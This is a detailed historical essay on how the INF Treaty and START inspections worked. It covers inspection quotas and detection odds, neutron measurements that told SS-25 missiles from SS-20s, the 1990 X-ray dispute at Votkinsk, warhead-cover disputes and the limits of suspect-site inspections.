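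One way to gauge the deterrent effect of 20 visits a year is to calculate the chance that a given site would be visited. If each side drew 20 different sites at random every year, from a list of 130 Soviet sites or 31 American ones, a given Soviet site would have a 20/130, or about 15 per cent, chance of a visit in one year. Its chance of at least one visit in three years would be 1 − (110/130)³, or about 39 per cent. For a given American site, the chances would be about 65 per cent in one year and 96 per cent over three. Over all 13 years, with the quotas falling on schedule, the chance would be about 78 per cent for the Soviet site and more than 99.9 per cent for the American one.

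The example treats every listed site as open to inspection throughout, although the missile plants never were, and it omits the rule that limited visits in any one allied country. Most importantly, it has governments choosing sites at random, whereas the United States could send its teams wherever satellite photographs or other intelligence looked odd. This raised the risk of being caught for a careless cheater and lowered it for a careful one. Even at the right base, inspectors might not find the missiles, since the host might have moved them after the first notice.

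The quota was better suited to catching a large programme of cheating at declared sites than a small one. A single Soviet base with hidden missiles had a fair chance of going three years without a visit. If the Soviet Union had kept undeclared missiles at five of its 130 sites, however, 20 random visits in the first year would have had about a 57 per cent chance of reaching at least one of them. With ten such sites, the chance would have been about 82 per cent.

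The example also shows what equal quotas do when one side has four times as many sites. To cover Soviet sites as densely as the Soviet Union could cover American ones, the United States would have needed about 84 visits a year. The negotiators did not give it that, but other kinds of inspection made up some of the difference, because their number depended on how many sites and missiles there were to check. The On-Site Inspection Agency's count up to June 1994 makes this visible:

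| Type of inspection | By the United States | By the Soviet Union and its successors |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (checking the initial data) | 117 | 34 |
| Closeout (confirming that a site had closed) | 100 | 27 |
| Elimination (watching destruction) | 137 | 109 |
| Short-notice | 105 | 105 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

Only the short-notice row is equal. The baseline and closeout inspections let American officers see most Soviet sites at least once or twice without using any of their quota. The short-notice visits were additional and were meant to make it risky to bring something back after the inspectors had gone.

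### The record to May 2001

Both sides used all 60 of their short-notice inspections in the first three years. They had to hurry at the end because the treaty did not let them carry unused inspections into the next year. Harahan describes the spring of 1991 as one of the busiest times of the treaty. Between March and May, more than 350 American inspectors went to the Soviet Union for inspections of all kinds, and another 350 helped escort Soviet teams.

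In those three years no team stayed beyond 24 hours, probably because a day was enough for ten people to search a missile base. But an extension needed the escort's consent, and a team that expected a refusal might not have asked.

The 105 visits by each side in the table are the full entitlement up to that point, 60 for the first three years and 45 for the next three. Neither side had lost a visit when the Soviet Union ended and its inspection rights were divided among Russia, Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

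Officials published conflicting totals for the whole period to May 2001. Steiner counted 540 American inspections and 311 by the other side. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) used the State Department's higher figures, which are probably mistaken, for a total of 1,391. A Russian general, Sergei Burutin, counted 770 American inspections and 440 Russian ones in Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001).

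Steiner's figures are the most believable, because the American total of 540 inspections fits the 1994 table. By June 1994 the United States had made 459, not counting the permanent monitoring at Votkinsk. Missile destruction was over, so almost all remaining inspections came under the short-notice quota, which allowed 80 more by May 2001, for a total of 539.

Russia and its partners had 80 visits left after the 275 in the 1994 table, which would make 355, but Steiner reported only 311. If he counted in the same way as the table, they left about 44 of those 80 visits unused, while the United States used all or nearly all of its own. This inference depends on two sets of figures seven years apart, and the agency's 1994 text gives slightly lower totals (452 and 270) than its table, but the gap is too large for a few miscounted visits to explain. Unused visits would also match Russian behaviour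 under START. Russia never took up its right to station monitors permanently at an American plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001).

Officials on both sides praised the inspections in public. When a Soviet Latvian newspaper asked General Lajoie in Riga at the end of 1988 whether he had any complaints about the Soviet side, he replied that the Soviets were carrying out the treaty "irreproachably" and that about 150 inspections had confirmed it. In May 2001 Steiner recalled "some apprehension" at the start but called the treaty a resounding success. The Russian Foreign Ministry described the work as valuable experience for other agreements.

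These statements are weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Lajoie was a guest speaking to his hosts' press, and Steiner was speaking at a ceremony. The protocol also forbade inspectors to disclose what they learned without their own government's permission, so the public might never have learned of an ambiguity that officials settled quietly. The parties certainly had details to work out. According to the State Department, the Special Verification Commission met 26 times in 13 years, and the parties amended their agreement on inspection procedures 16 times. The inspections continued through the 1991 Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which is better evidence that the procedure worked than these statements are.

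Inspectors may have had little left to find on the later visits. The last declared missiles were gone by May 1991, and 125 of each side's 185 short-notice inspections came after that date. At an empty base, a team could do little more than confirm that it was still empty. But the Soviet army had converted some of the old SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and inspectors needed their radiation detectors there.

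## Telling permitted SS-25 missiles from banned SS-20s

The INF Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, whose range of about 10,500 kilometres was well above the treaty's upper limit. An inspector standing next to the two missiles would have had trouble telling them apart. Both travelled in a sealed canister on the truck that launched them. The canisters were similar in size and weight, and the first stages inside them looked alike. The differences that mattered to inspectors, most of them from Harahan, were these:

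| | SS-20 | SS-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Under the INF Treaty | Banned | Permitted |
| Stages | Two | Three |
| Length of second stage | 2.87 metres | 3.07 metres |
| Nuclear warheads | Three | One |

*How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes the American worry that the Soviets would sneak an SS-20 out inside a slightly larger SS-25. Senator Jesse Helms raised the possibility of SS-20s in SS-25 canisters at the Senate's hearings on the treaty. This would have spared the Soviet Union most of the usual difficulties of cheating, because a disguised SS-20 could have been kept at an ordinary base among crews lawfully training on a similar weapon.

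The *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (U.S. Department of State, 1987) lets a country build a permitted missile with one stage that looks like a stage of a banned missile, provided that the two stages are not interchangeable and no other stages look alike. The Soviet Union therefore did not have to redesign the SS-25. Inspectors could identify an SS-25 by its second stage if they could find a way to measure it inside a closed canister.

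A disguised SS-20 might have left the Votkinsk plant as a new SS-25, or been kept at a converted SS-20 base or a base built for SS-25s. The Americans had monitors at the plant and neutron detectors for the converted bases. They had no right to enter the new bases, which were not on the treaty's list, so they relied on satellites there.

### Counting neutrons at the converted bases

During the talks, the Soviet Union said it planned to convert some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases. The converted bases remained open to short-notice inspection as former INF sites, on the usual timetable. But the treaty let inspectors examine a permitted missile's canister only from the outside, and they could not tell what was inside by measuring it.

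The plutonium in a nuclear warhead gives off fast neutrons that pass through the wall of a missile canister, and three warheads produce a different pattern from one. After what Harahan calls considerable discussion, the Soviet Union agreed to let inspectors measure these neutrons from outside. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. weapons laboratory, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The treaty did not require either country to destroy its warheads, and the owner removed the nuclear device before destroying a missile and could keep the device. Inspectors measured warheads only to identify the missile underneath.

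Sandia designed the detectors. According to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*, a set with two detectors weighed about 200 pounds and filled four cases.

In the summer of 1989, Commander Williams, whose team had measured the Soviet missiles the year before, took a special team to two Soviet bases, one with SS-20s and one with SS-25s. They measured the neutrons coming from the canisters at each base, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the figures on the spot. Inspectors used these readings as benchmarks in later inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union then wrote the procedure into the *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which their ambassadors signed on 21 December 1989.

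At a converted base, the check went as follows:

1. The inspectors set up the detector outside each canister and took a reading while the escorts watched. Both sides recorded and processed the data.
2. They compared the reading with the benchmark. If the difference was no more than 50 per cent, both sides accepted that the missile was not one the treaty banned.
3. If the difference was larger, the host had to open the canister and let the inspectors look.
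4. After the last reading, the inspectors could pick any one canister at random, and the host had to open it even if every missile had passed.

A simplified example shows why such a wide tolerance could work. Suppose every warhead gave off the same number of neutrons and the SS-25 benchmark was 100. Any reading from 50 to 150 would pass. An SS-20, with its three warheads, would read about 300 and fail, so the inspectors did not need a precise instrument. A narrower tolerance would have forced the hosts to open canisters over small differences between warheads or in detector position.

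In the same example, an SS-20 carrying only one warhead would also read about 100 and pass. Real warheads differed in design, so the readings might not have matched so closely, but the detector responded to warheads and could not identify a missile by itself. Opening a canister at random helped to make up for this weakness, because inspectors could recognise the missile by sight. The chance of discovery depended on how many missiles the host had disguised. At a base with nine canisters, each inspection would have had an 11 per cent chance of finding a single disguised SS-20 and a 33 per cent chance of finding one of three. If all nine were SS-20s, the inspectors were certain to find one.

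Opening these canisters also went further than the 1987 treaty, which had limited inspectors to the outside. The two governments took two years after the signing to settle this. Until the summer of 1989, inspectors had the right to use detectors but had no benchmark readings to compare the results with.

### Opening the roofs at the new bases

At bases built for the SS-25, the United States could require the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs and bring the missiles outside for satellites to photograph. It could make six such requests a year, for one base at a time. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988), the staff history of the talks, records that the United States insisted on this right because the SS-25 and SS-20 had similar first stages.

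The treaty gave both countries this right, but only the Soviet Union had the kind of base it covered. The right did not extend to former SS-20 bases, which inspectors could visit in person.

A satellite could count the launchers and identify the type of truck carrying each missile. An SS-20 on its own truck would have stood out because its launcher had six axles and the SS-25's had seven. But a satellite would have missed an SS-20 in an SS-25 canister on an SS-25 truck, because it could not have measured the second stage inside. The staff history claims only that the measure would "aid" in determining whether there were SS-20s at these bases. It worked best against simpler forms of cheating, such as parking leftover SS-20 launchers in spare garages.

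The right was also temporary, set to end when a START treaty entered into force or after three years, whichever came first. The three years ran out at the start of June 1991, two months before Bush and Gorbachev signed START and three and a half years before the treaty took effect.

### The gates at Votkinsk and Magna

If the Votkinsk plant could not ship new SS-20s, the Soviet Union could disguise as SS-25s only those it had already built and hidden. The first American monitors, 24 people under Colonel Douglas Englund, arrived on 2 July 1988 in Votkinsk, a city of 100,000 people that was closed to foreigners and about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow. They worked in shifts around the clock, watching the gate and patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter.

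Any vehicle large enough to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage had to leave the plant through one gate, with one road and one rail line. The plant had to declare beforehand whether a large shipment contained a missile. If it declared none, the Americans could look inside the vehicle. If it declared a missile, they could weigh the canister, measure it from outside and image its contents. Eight times a year they could also have the front of a canister opened and measure the stages, but the missile had to stay inside.

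For the images, the United States planned to use a large X-ray machine sold as CargoScan. A cable would pull the railcar between an X-ray source and a detector, and the Americans would measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, looking for a difference of 20 centimetres.

Hughes Technical Services, an American contractor, supplied up to 23 of the 30 monitors, including technicians, linguists and cooks. The monitors lived beside the plant in a compound of about two and a half acres. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991, wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, that the Russians refused about as often as they agreed, and that escorts accompanied every outing. Still, Lifflander reports at least half a dozen marriages between American monitors and the young Soviet linguists who worked with them.

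Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, where the Soviet monitors were stationed, had stopped making Pershing II motors in June 1987. No missile still in production in the United States resembled a banned one, so the United States had no equivalent of the SS-25 problem. Harahan says that it opened the plant "for reasons of reciprocity". Under the treaty, from the end of the second year, each country would lose the right to keep monitors at the other's plant if neither assembled a missile with a stage resembling one from a banned missile for twelve months.

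The work at Magna was simpler. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the 185-acre site each week, and the Soviet monitors checked whether anything leaving it was as large as the first stage of a Pershing II. At first this meant a cylinder 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. The 1989 memorandum cut the length to 3.25 metres, so the Soviets could check somewhat shorter cargo. They had the same right to an X-ray machine as the Americans but chose not to install one. The Americans did without the road and rail scales that the treaty allowed.

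### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The treaty required the Soviet Union to enable the Americans to set up their monitoring system within six months, by the end of 1988. CargoScan took much longer. Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, Soviet engineers had to put up a building with a rail spur and a shielding wall, and the Americans had to ship and test the machine. The main modules were in place by mid-November 1989, and Soviet officials said final installation could go ahead. The X-ray source went in during January 1990, after the ambassadors had signed the memorandum. American experts tested it and declared it ready.

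Harahan's history, written for the American inspection agency, is the main account of what followed, and it gives the Soviet case only in outline.

In late February, Soviet officials at the plant raised several objections about the storage of the magnetic tapes that held the images, the procedures for operating the machine jointly, and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each objection. He argued that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised both the machine and the way the Americans meant to use it, but the Soviets disagreed.

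On 1 March the plant declared that a railcar with a missile was about to leave. The Americans measured the railcar, concluded that it held a missile, and asked to scan it. The Soviets refused to move it into the scanner because they had not yet agreed that the machine was ready for use. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a climate-controlled building inside the American compound. It stayed there for eight days, and the Americans watched it constantly while officials in Washington and Moscow considered the problem.

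On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar out immediately and that more would follow without being scanned. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister under the clause that allowed eight viewings a year, which they did. Later that day, two more railcars carrying missiles left the plant. The Americans inspected them by hand and objected to their departure but could not stop them.

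James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. The two governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, led by George Look from the Pentagon and Lev Kokurin from the Soviet defence industry. After five days they agreed on technical and operating changes that met the Soviet concerns. According to Harahan, the changes did not reduce what the X-ray machine could do under the memorandum. By the end of March the Americans were X-raying railcars as they left.

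Three missiles had left the plant without an X-ray. The Americans had looked into one canister, and Harahan does not mention them looking into the other two. The missing X-rays added little to the risk that an SS-20 had slipped through, because the monitors had not X-rayed any SS-25 leaving Votkinsk in the twenty months since July 1988. They had relied on outside measurements and a few opened canisters. Washington treated the incident as serious because the Soviets had refused to honour a right that the Americans considered settled, and had then sent the trains out over American objections.

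The Soviet motives are less clear. A government hiding an SS-20 in the first railcar is unlikely to have left it under American guard for eight days and then opened it on request. The objection about tapes suggests a concern that Americans could take away a stored image of the Soviet Union's newest mobile missile and study it for years, for purposes unrelated to the length of its second stage. Harahan does not spell out the Soviet reasoning, however, and officials who simply wanted to delay the machine could have raised the same points. Five days of technical talks were enough to meet the concerns, which makes it more likely that they were real.

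### One narrow question

At both the plant and the converted bases, the Americans wanted to know only whether a canister held an SS-20. They did not need to know how accurate the SS-25 was or how its warhead worked, and the procedures revealed little about either. Inspectors could tell one warhead from three by counting neutrons, which did not reveal a warhead's design. They could clear a missile at the gate if its second stage was 3.07 metres long. These limits made it easier for the Soviet Union to admit inspectors to bases that housed one of its most modern weapons.

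Inspectors also saw part of the missile when the host opened a canister, which is probably one reason the host had to open only one per inspection at a converted base and eight a year at Votkinsk. Those who visited a working SS-25 base saw how the army ran it. General Lajoie said in September 1988, after the first round of inspections, that the United States now knew more about Soviet forces generally. But this knowledge was mostly of bases and routines, which any officer would learn about from a day on the site.

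American inspectors went on to use the neutron detectors built to tell SS-25s from SS-20s under START and then under New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced it, to confirm that objects the host called non-nuclear really were. The New START rule, quoted in *Neutron and Gamma Measurements During a Verification Exercise in Switzerland* (2023), is as narrow as the INF one. The inspectors calculate a comparison number, and if the average neutron reading is no higher, both sides record the object as non-nuclear.

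The INF monitors left Votkinsk and Magna when the treaty's inspection rights ended in 2001. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START but could no longer X-ray the canisters, because START did not allow it, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the successor to the On-Site Inspection Agency. Instead, they measured and inspected each canister and recorded a serial number marked on the missile. The quarrel of 1990 may have made negotiators wary of imaging. They also had less need for it, because START limited the SS-25 itself and the monitors' main job was to count the missiles coming out.

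## START inspections at declared sites and the disputes they produced

The first START inspections began on 1 March 1995. At a Pentagon briefing the week before, Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who then ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, compared the process to auditing a bank account. Each side would spend 120 days visiting every declared site to check the other's figures, and then make spot checks. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), American teams had 65 sites to visit in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the other side had 36 in the United States. Some of the American sites had until recently been closed to the public.

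With equal quotas, the share of sites each side could inspect differed less under START than under the INF Treaty, where the Soviet Union had about four times as many sites as the United States. Fifteen visits a year under START could cover about 23 per cent of the 65 Soviet sites and 42 per cent of the 36 American sites.

### Seven kinds of short-notice inspection

START limited bombers, submarine missiles and warheads as well as land-based missiles, so its inspectors had more to check. The American government's analysis of the inspection rules, published by the Federation of American Scientists, lists seven types of short-notice inspection:

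| Type | Purpose | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Check the first data exchange | One at each declared site |
| New facility | Make the same check at a site declared later | One, within 60 days of notice |
| Data update | Check the regularly updated figures | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections |
| Suspect-site | Look for secret assembly of mobile missiles at listed factories | Part of the same 15 |
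| Reentry vehicle | Check the number of warheads on one missile | 10 a year |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Account for mobile launchers after an exercise | Up to 40 per cent of the bases that took part |
| Formerly declared facility | Check that a closed site is still closed | 3 a year |

Teams could carry out each type of inspection that had a yearly quota no more than twice a year at the same site. The cap spared any one base from constant disruption. It also meant that a commander who had already received two data update inspections could expect no more of them until the next year, although a missile base might still receive an inspection to count warheads.

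The *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (official State Department text) kept the INF notice periods for most of these visits. The host again had nine hours to get the team to the site.

Unlike an INF team, which had to fly home after one short-notice visit, a START team could go on to another site, which the treaty called a sequential inspection. The team leader had to announce this before the end of the briefing at the first site, but did not have to name the next site until the first inspection was over. If the leader named it while still at the first site, the host had 18 hours to get the team there, because the second site might be far away and the aircrew needed rest. If the team went back to the airport first, the host had the usual nine hours.

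Sequential inspections gave the host about as much warning as a new arrival would have, and they saved the inspecting side an international flight. The team had to choose its next site from those the treaty assigned to the same point of entry, and it could not return to a site it had already inspected on that trip. A Russian team still had many sites to choose from, because the United States had only two points of entry, Washington and San Francisco.

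### What could not leave the site

Under START, as under the INF Treaty, pre-inspection restrictions began one hour after the scheduled time for naming the site. From then on, no item of inspection and nothing large enough to contain one could leave a missile site.

The restrictions lasted until the end of the briefing, when the inspectors could start guarding the gates and large building doors themselves, as INF teams did. START's restrictions still did not cover the time between the first notice and the naming of the site.

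Under START's size criterion, inspectors could treat a container, vehicle or building as large enough to hold an item of inspection if its dimensions were at least 97 per cent of the item's. For a hypothetical missile stage 8 metres long and 2 metres across, a crate 7.8 metres long and 2 metres wide would be large enough, and the host would have to show what was in it. A crate 7.7 metres long would not be, unless some shorter item would fit inside. Inspectors had to compare each crate with every relevant item, since a short, wide stage and a long, thin one could need different crates.

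Elsewhere the treaty accepted any measurement of a missile within three per cent of the declared figure, to allow for manufacturing differences and the difficulty of measuring in the field. The imaginary stage could therefore have been 7.76 metres long without breaking the rules. If the threshold had been exactly 8 metres, a host could have refused to open a crate large enough to hold it.

American negotiators worried that a solid-fuel motor, the main part of a mobile missile's first stage, could leave a factory without the rest of the stage and go to a secret site for assembly. They wanted the size criterion to cover these motors. Soviet negotiators agreed but said that, for political reasons, the treaty could not state this, because START did not limit the number of motors. The treaty therefore refers to an "agreed percentage" of the first stage's length, but no percentage appears anywhere.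 The Federation of American Scientists' text calls the phrase a euphemism. To apply the criterion, the two sides agreed to exhibit the first stages of the SS-25 and the American Peacekeeper missile so that inspectors could measure the motor inside, and they listed the dimensions in an annex.

When a container was large enough, the escort could choose to satisfy the inspectors by measuring it, opening it or removing its contents, according to the State Department's *Procedures for the Inspection of Covered Objects*. If measurement showed that a missile would fit, the escort then had to open the container or remove its contents. For a building, measuring the doors could be enough, because a missile too large to fit through them could not be inside.

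Launch canisters had their own rule. If the host said that a canister held a missile, inspectors could look at it and measure it from outside, but it stayed closed. If the host said that it was empty, the host had to prove it, for example by removing an end cap. This difference makes sense because the treaty limited the number of missiles. A canister declared full counted towards the host's limit, so the host had little to gain by declaring an empty one full, but it could keep a missile out of the count by declaring a full one empty.

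Mobile missiles also carried serial numbers, which inspectors could read at the base and compare with the treaty's list. A hidden missile would have had the wrong number or none, even if the total at the base was correct.

### Calling the mobile launchers home

A base for road-mobile missiles had a maintenance facility and several "restricted areas" where the launchers parked, some of them 100 kilometres or more away. On any given day, some of the launchers might be out on the roads. An inspector who counted only the launchers present could not have told whether the missing ones were on patrol or had never existed, and a host with too many launchers could have hidden the extras by sending them out on the roads.

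When inspectors named a base for road-mobile missiles for a data update inspection, START gave the host 24 hours to return the base's launchers to their restricted areas. The exceptions were launchers in maintenance, those moving to another base and those kept away by circumstances beyond the host's control. If such circumstances kept a launcher away, the escort had to give the inspectors its coordinates or take them to see it. The inspectors did not need to reach the base until the 24 hours were up.

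Before the end of the briefing, the team leader picked one restricted area to inspect. The host then had five hours to get the inspectors there, or eight if the area was at least 100 kilometres from the maintenance facility. No launcher could leave that area in the meantime. At the other areas, the ban on movement lasted six hours after the briefing, which made it harder to move launchers between areas once the host knew which one the inspectors would see.

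The team saw only one area and the maintenance facility, so a spare launcher parked in a different area would have gone undetected unless a satellite spotted it.

START also allowed inspections after exercises, because launchers returning from the forest could have brought an extra one with them. The host had to report the end of each exercise, and the other side then had 48 hours to get its teams to the airport and name the bases they would visit. It could choose up to 40 per cent of the bases that had taken part, and always at least one. At those bases, inspectors could enter every restricted area and read the serial number on each missile. These inspections did not count towards the yearly quotas.

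### The exemption for air bases

Bombers did not have to fly home for a data update inspection. If more than 30 per cent of a base's inspectable bombers would be away, the escort had to tell the inspection team at the airport. The team could then go anyway, choose another site, or leave without the visit counting against its quota.

The treaty also gave each side an absolute right to temporarily exempt an air base from data update inspections. The United States insisted on this because its heavy bombers also flew conventional missions, as they had just done in the Gulf War, and it did not want Russian inspectors arriving while crews prepared for an attack. Washington offered to limit how often and for how long either side could use the exemption. Soviet negotiators refused to write such limits into the treaty because agreeing on rules for the exemption would have looked like approving American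 wars against other countries in advance.

The exemption was looser than the one the United States had offered. The two sides agreed to use it rarely and for reasons unrelated to each other. A government had to give a reason but did not have to describe the operation it was planning.

An open-ended right to refuse inspections would have been dangerous at a mobile-missile base, because mobile missiles are easy to move and hide. It mattered less at an air base, because bombers are large, need long runways, and can be counted in satellite images when parked outside. Inspectors were most useful for checking which bombers could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and that check could usually wait until the exemption ended.

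The United States kept its newest bomber, the B-2, almost entirely out of START inspections. Inspectors at a B-2 base could enter only the weapons storage area until the Air Force tested a long-range nuclear cruise missile from the bomber.

### Counting the warheads on one missile

Govan told reporters that counting warheads was probably the most intrusive thing the inspectors would do. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, so counting reentry vehicles amounts to counting warheads. START counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same fixed number of warheads, and inspectors had to check that a particular missile did not carry more.

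If a Russian team named F.E. Warren, an American base for silo missiles in Wyoming, the Americans could not open any closed silo from one hour after the scheduled time for naming the site. At silos that were already open, they could not remove or install a missile's front section. Each missile therefore kept the warheads it had when the restrictions began, before the Americans knew which missile the Russians would choose. At a submarine base, submarines could not enter dry dock or sail more than five kilometres from the base.

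After the briefing, the escort gave the team leader a diagram of the silos, and the leader chose one in writing. The leader could also choose a silo that the Americans had declared empty and send up to four inspectors to check it. If they found a missile in it, they could inspect that missile too, without it counting against their quota. The Americans had eight hours to get the team to the chosen silo.

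The State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections* describes what came next:

1. The escort gave the inspectors a place to stand, normally within 50 metres of the silo, where they could see its upper edge and every vehicle that came or went.
2. The Americans opened the silo. From that moment the inspectors could watch continuously to make sure that nobody removed a warhead.
3. The Americans could show the front section in the silo or drive it somewhere else. If they drove it, the inspectors looked inside the vehicle beforehand, followed it without losing sight of it, and looked inside again after it had been unloaded.
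4. Technicians removed the shroud that covered the warheads. They could do this out of sight, while the inspectors watched or sealed the exits.
5. The Americans could put covers over the warheads and the platform that held them. The inspectors could look at the covers first, and measure any hard ones.
6. The inspectors had 15 minutes to look at the front section from a spot no more than five metres away.
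7. If the escort said that some object was not a warhead, the escort had to prove it.

The inspectors spent hours making sure that nobody had removed a warhead and only a quarter of an hour counting the warheads. The covers hid the warheads' design and sometimes their number. The Congressional Research Service points out that the host did not have to reveal how many warheads a missile carried if it carried fewer than the treaty assigned to it. The inspectors only needed to see that the missile did not carry more than that number.

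Ten inspections a year could help discourage large-scale cheating, but they could not establish how many warheads a country had and were not intended to. If a tenth of a country's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have had about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one of those missiles. If one missile in a hundred had carried extras, the chance would have been about 10 per cent, but so few overloaded missiles would have added very little to a force of up to 6,000 warheads.

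### The record to December 2009

After the baseline period, the quotas allowed each side 28 visits a year, or roughly 400 by the time START expired. Adding one baseline inspection at each site Govan counted raises the maximum to about 470 visits by the United States and 440 by the other side. These totals exclude inspections of new sites, exercises, closures and destroyed weapons.

According to a Washington Post report summarised in the Ploughshares Fund's *Lack of Inspections in Russia Put U.S. Security At Risk* (2010), American inspections took place every few weeks. The annual quota of 28 visits, spread evenly, would be one every 13 days. The United States therefore seems to have used a good part of its quota, though "every few weeks" is too vague to show that it used all 28 visits.

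On the former Soviet side, Russia carried out most of the inspections. The treaty gave inspection rights to all four countries that had inherited Soviet weapons, but Govan said that Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had financial reasons not to run their own.

According to *Russians make history as START draws to end* (Knee, 2009), Russian inspectors made their last warhead count at F.E. Warren in September 2009. The treaty expired on 5 December, and neither country had the right to inspect the other's long-range nuclear forces until New START inspections began in the spring of 2011.

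### Disputes over warhead covers

When a reporter asked Govan in 1995 what his agency could do if a country was less open than it should be, he replied that the government could raise the matter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission. The commission also fixed the treaty where the negotiators had left out a few provisions by mistake. In November 2005 it ended its twenty-seventh session by settling a dispute over the American Trident II, a submarine missile that counted as carrying eight warheads.

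During inspections, the Americans put a hard cover over the Trident II's front section, and the other side was not satisfied that the covered missile held no more than eight warheads. Scoop's *JCIC-XXVII* (2005), a cable from the American delegation in Geneva, contains the American statement that settled the dispute. In it, the United States promised to add a measurement to every Trident II warhead inspection, following a three-day demonstration in February 2005 at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia.

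After their usual 15 minutes, two pairs of inspectors would in turn watch American technicians measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. At Kings Bay this distance had been 23 centimetres for one configuration of the missile and 24 for the other. If both measurements were within three centimetres of the Kings Bay figure, the technicians had fitted the cover in the same way as at the demonstration. The inspectors would then put an asterisk in their report in place of the number of warheads, with a note that they had "indirectly confirmed" that there were no more than eight.

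The measurement was weaker proof than counting the warheads. It showed only where the cover sat, so it relied on the evidence from Kings Bay that a cover in that position could not hide a ninth warhead. But the other side had attended the demonstration and could judge that evidence for itself, and the Americans did not have to uncover the warheads.

The United States had a similar complaint about Russia. American compliance reports said that covers on some Russian missiles hindered inspectors in counting the warheads. Each government was trying to protect the design of its own warheads while counting the other's. START required that covers not hamper the count, but it did not specify what they had to look like.

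New START required a separate cover for each reentry vehicle, mainly because the treaty counted the warheads actually on each missile and inspectors needed to see the exact number. Separate covers also left less to argue about.

### The accusations of 2010

Some disputes continued after the treaty ended. In July 2010 the State Department published its first general report on arms control compliance since 2005, which Republican senators had asked to see before they voted on New START. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Complied With START, State Dept. Says* (2010) describes the report's issues as long-standing and already made public in earlier reports.

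Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, said that month that some American complaints were still open when START expired. According to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (2010), she added that none of them amounted to an allegation of cheating, and that the two governments had settled the most important ones before the New START talks began. She had good reason to play the disputes down because she was trying to get a treaty through the Senate. Still, publicly claiming that Russia had complied would have been risky if American inspectors had found missiles or warheads over the limits.

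The Russian Foreign Ministry answered on 7 August with a 13-page list of alleged American violations of several treaties. The Hindu reports three of the complaints about START. Russia said the United States had converted some missile launchers to fire missile-defense interceptors, refitted B-1 bombers for conventional weapons, and withheld flight data from some Trident II launches on the grounds that the missiles belonged to Britain, which was not a party to START.

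The ministry said that the United States had never resolved Russia's concerns while the treaty was in force. A State Department spokeswoman replied, "We have met our obligations under START" (China Daily, 2010). Christopher Ford, a former arms control official in the George W. Bush administration, had just attacked the State Department's report in two essays. He was even more critical of the Russian report in *Russia Takes a Swing at Compliance Analysis*, calling it "quite a rambling mess" (Ford, 2010).

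The timing suggests that Moscow was mainly responding to the American report, but its complaints may still have had merit. They were also harder to settle than the complaint about the Trident II cover. That dispute was about the number of warheads under the cover, and a measurement could bring the two sides closer. Both governments knew that the B-1s carried conventional weapons and that the United States had withheld the flight data. They disagreed about whether START allowed these practices, and there was no arbiter to decide.

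## START's suspect-site inspections and their short list of facilities

Inspectors at a START missile base could check what the host had declared there, but not whether a factory elsewhere was assembling undeclared missiles. START's suspect-site inspections partly addressed this problem by covering a handful of plants that the two governments had agreed on beforehand.

### The fear of a second assembly line

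START let each side station monitors at the gates of the plants where the other side finished its mobile missiles. According to the Heritage Foundation's *New START*, the Americans could monitor Votkinsk, which assembled the SS-25, and Pavlograd in Ukraine, which assembled the SS-24. The Soviets could monitor the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah, which finished the stage of the Peacekeeper that START counted as the missile.

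A government that wanted extra mobile missiles could have sent the parts to another plant and assembled them there. No foreign monitor would have seen the finished missiles leave, so nobody would have added them to the total.

American negotiators worried most about the solid-fuel motor of the first stage. According to the American government's analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet side had told them that its mobile missiles left the factory only fully assembled and in their launch canisters. If so, a separate first-stage motor would normally be found only where the Soviet Union made, stored or tested such motors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that each side had to list those places in its data exchange. START then banned the motors from the other facilities open to short-notice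 inspection.

### From any suspected place to three plants a side

Reagan and Gorbachev had described a much broader right at the Washington summit of December 1987. Their joint statement called for short-notice inspections wherever either side suspected secret "deployment, production, storage or repair" of long-range weapons. Under this wording, the suspecting side would choose the site. But the inspections were to follow "agreed-upon procedures", which did not yet exist, so the negotiators could still narrow the right considerably.

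A secret comment by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, describes one attempt by officials in Washington to decide which facilities such a right should cover. The comment has no visible date, and the government released it in 2019. The officials had proposed mandatory suspect-site inspections for any facility "capable" of storing a missile that START limited, and they counted a facility as capable if it could store a missile the size of a Lance. They also wanted to inspect makers of solid-fuel motors that had equipment of the right size for long-range missiles.

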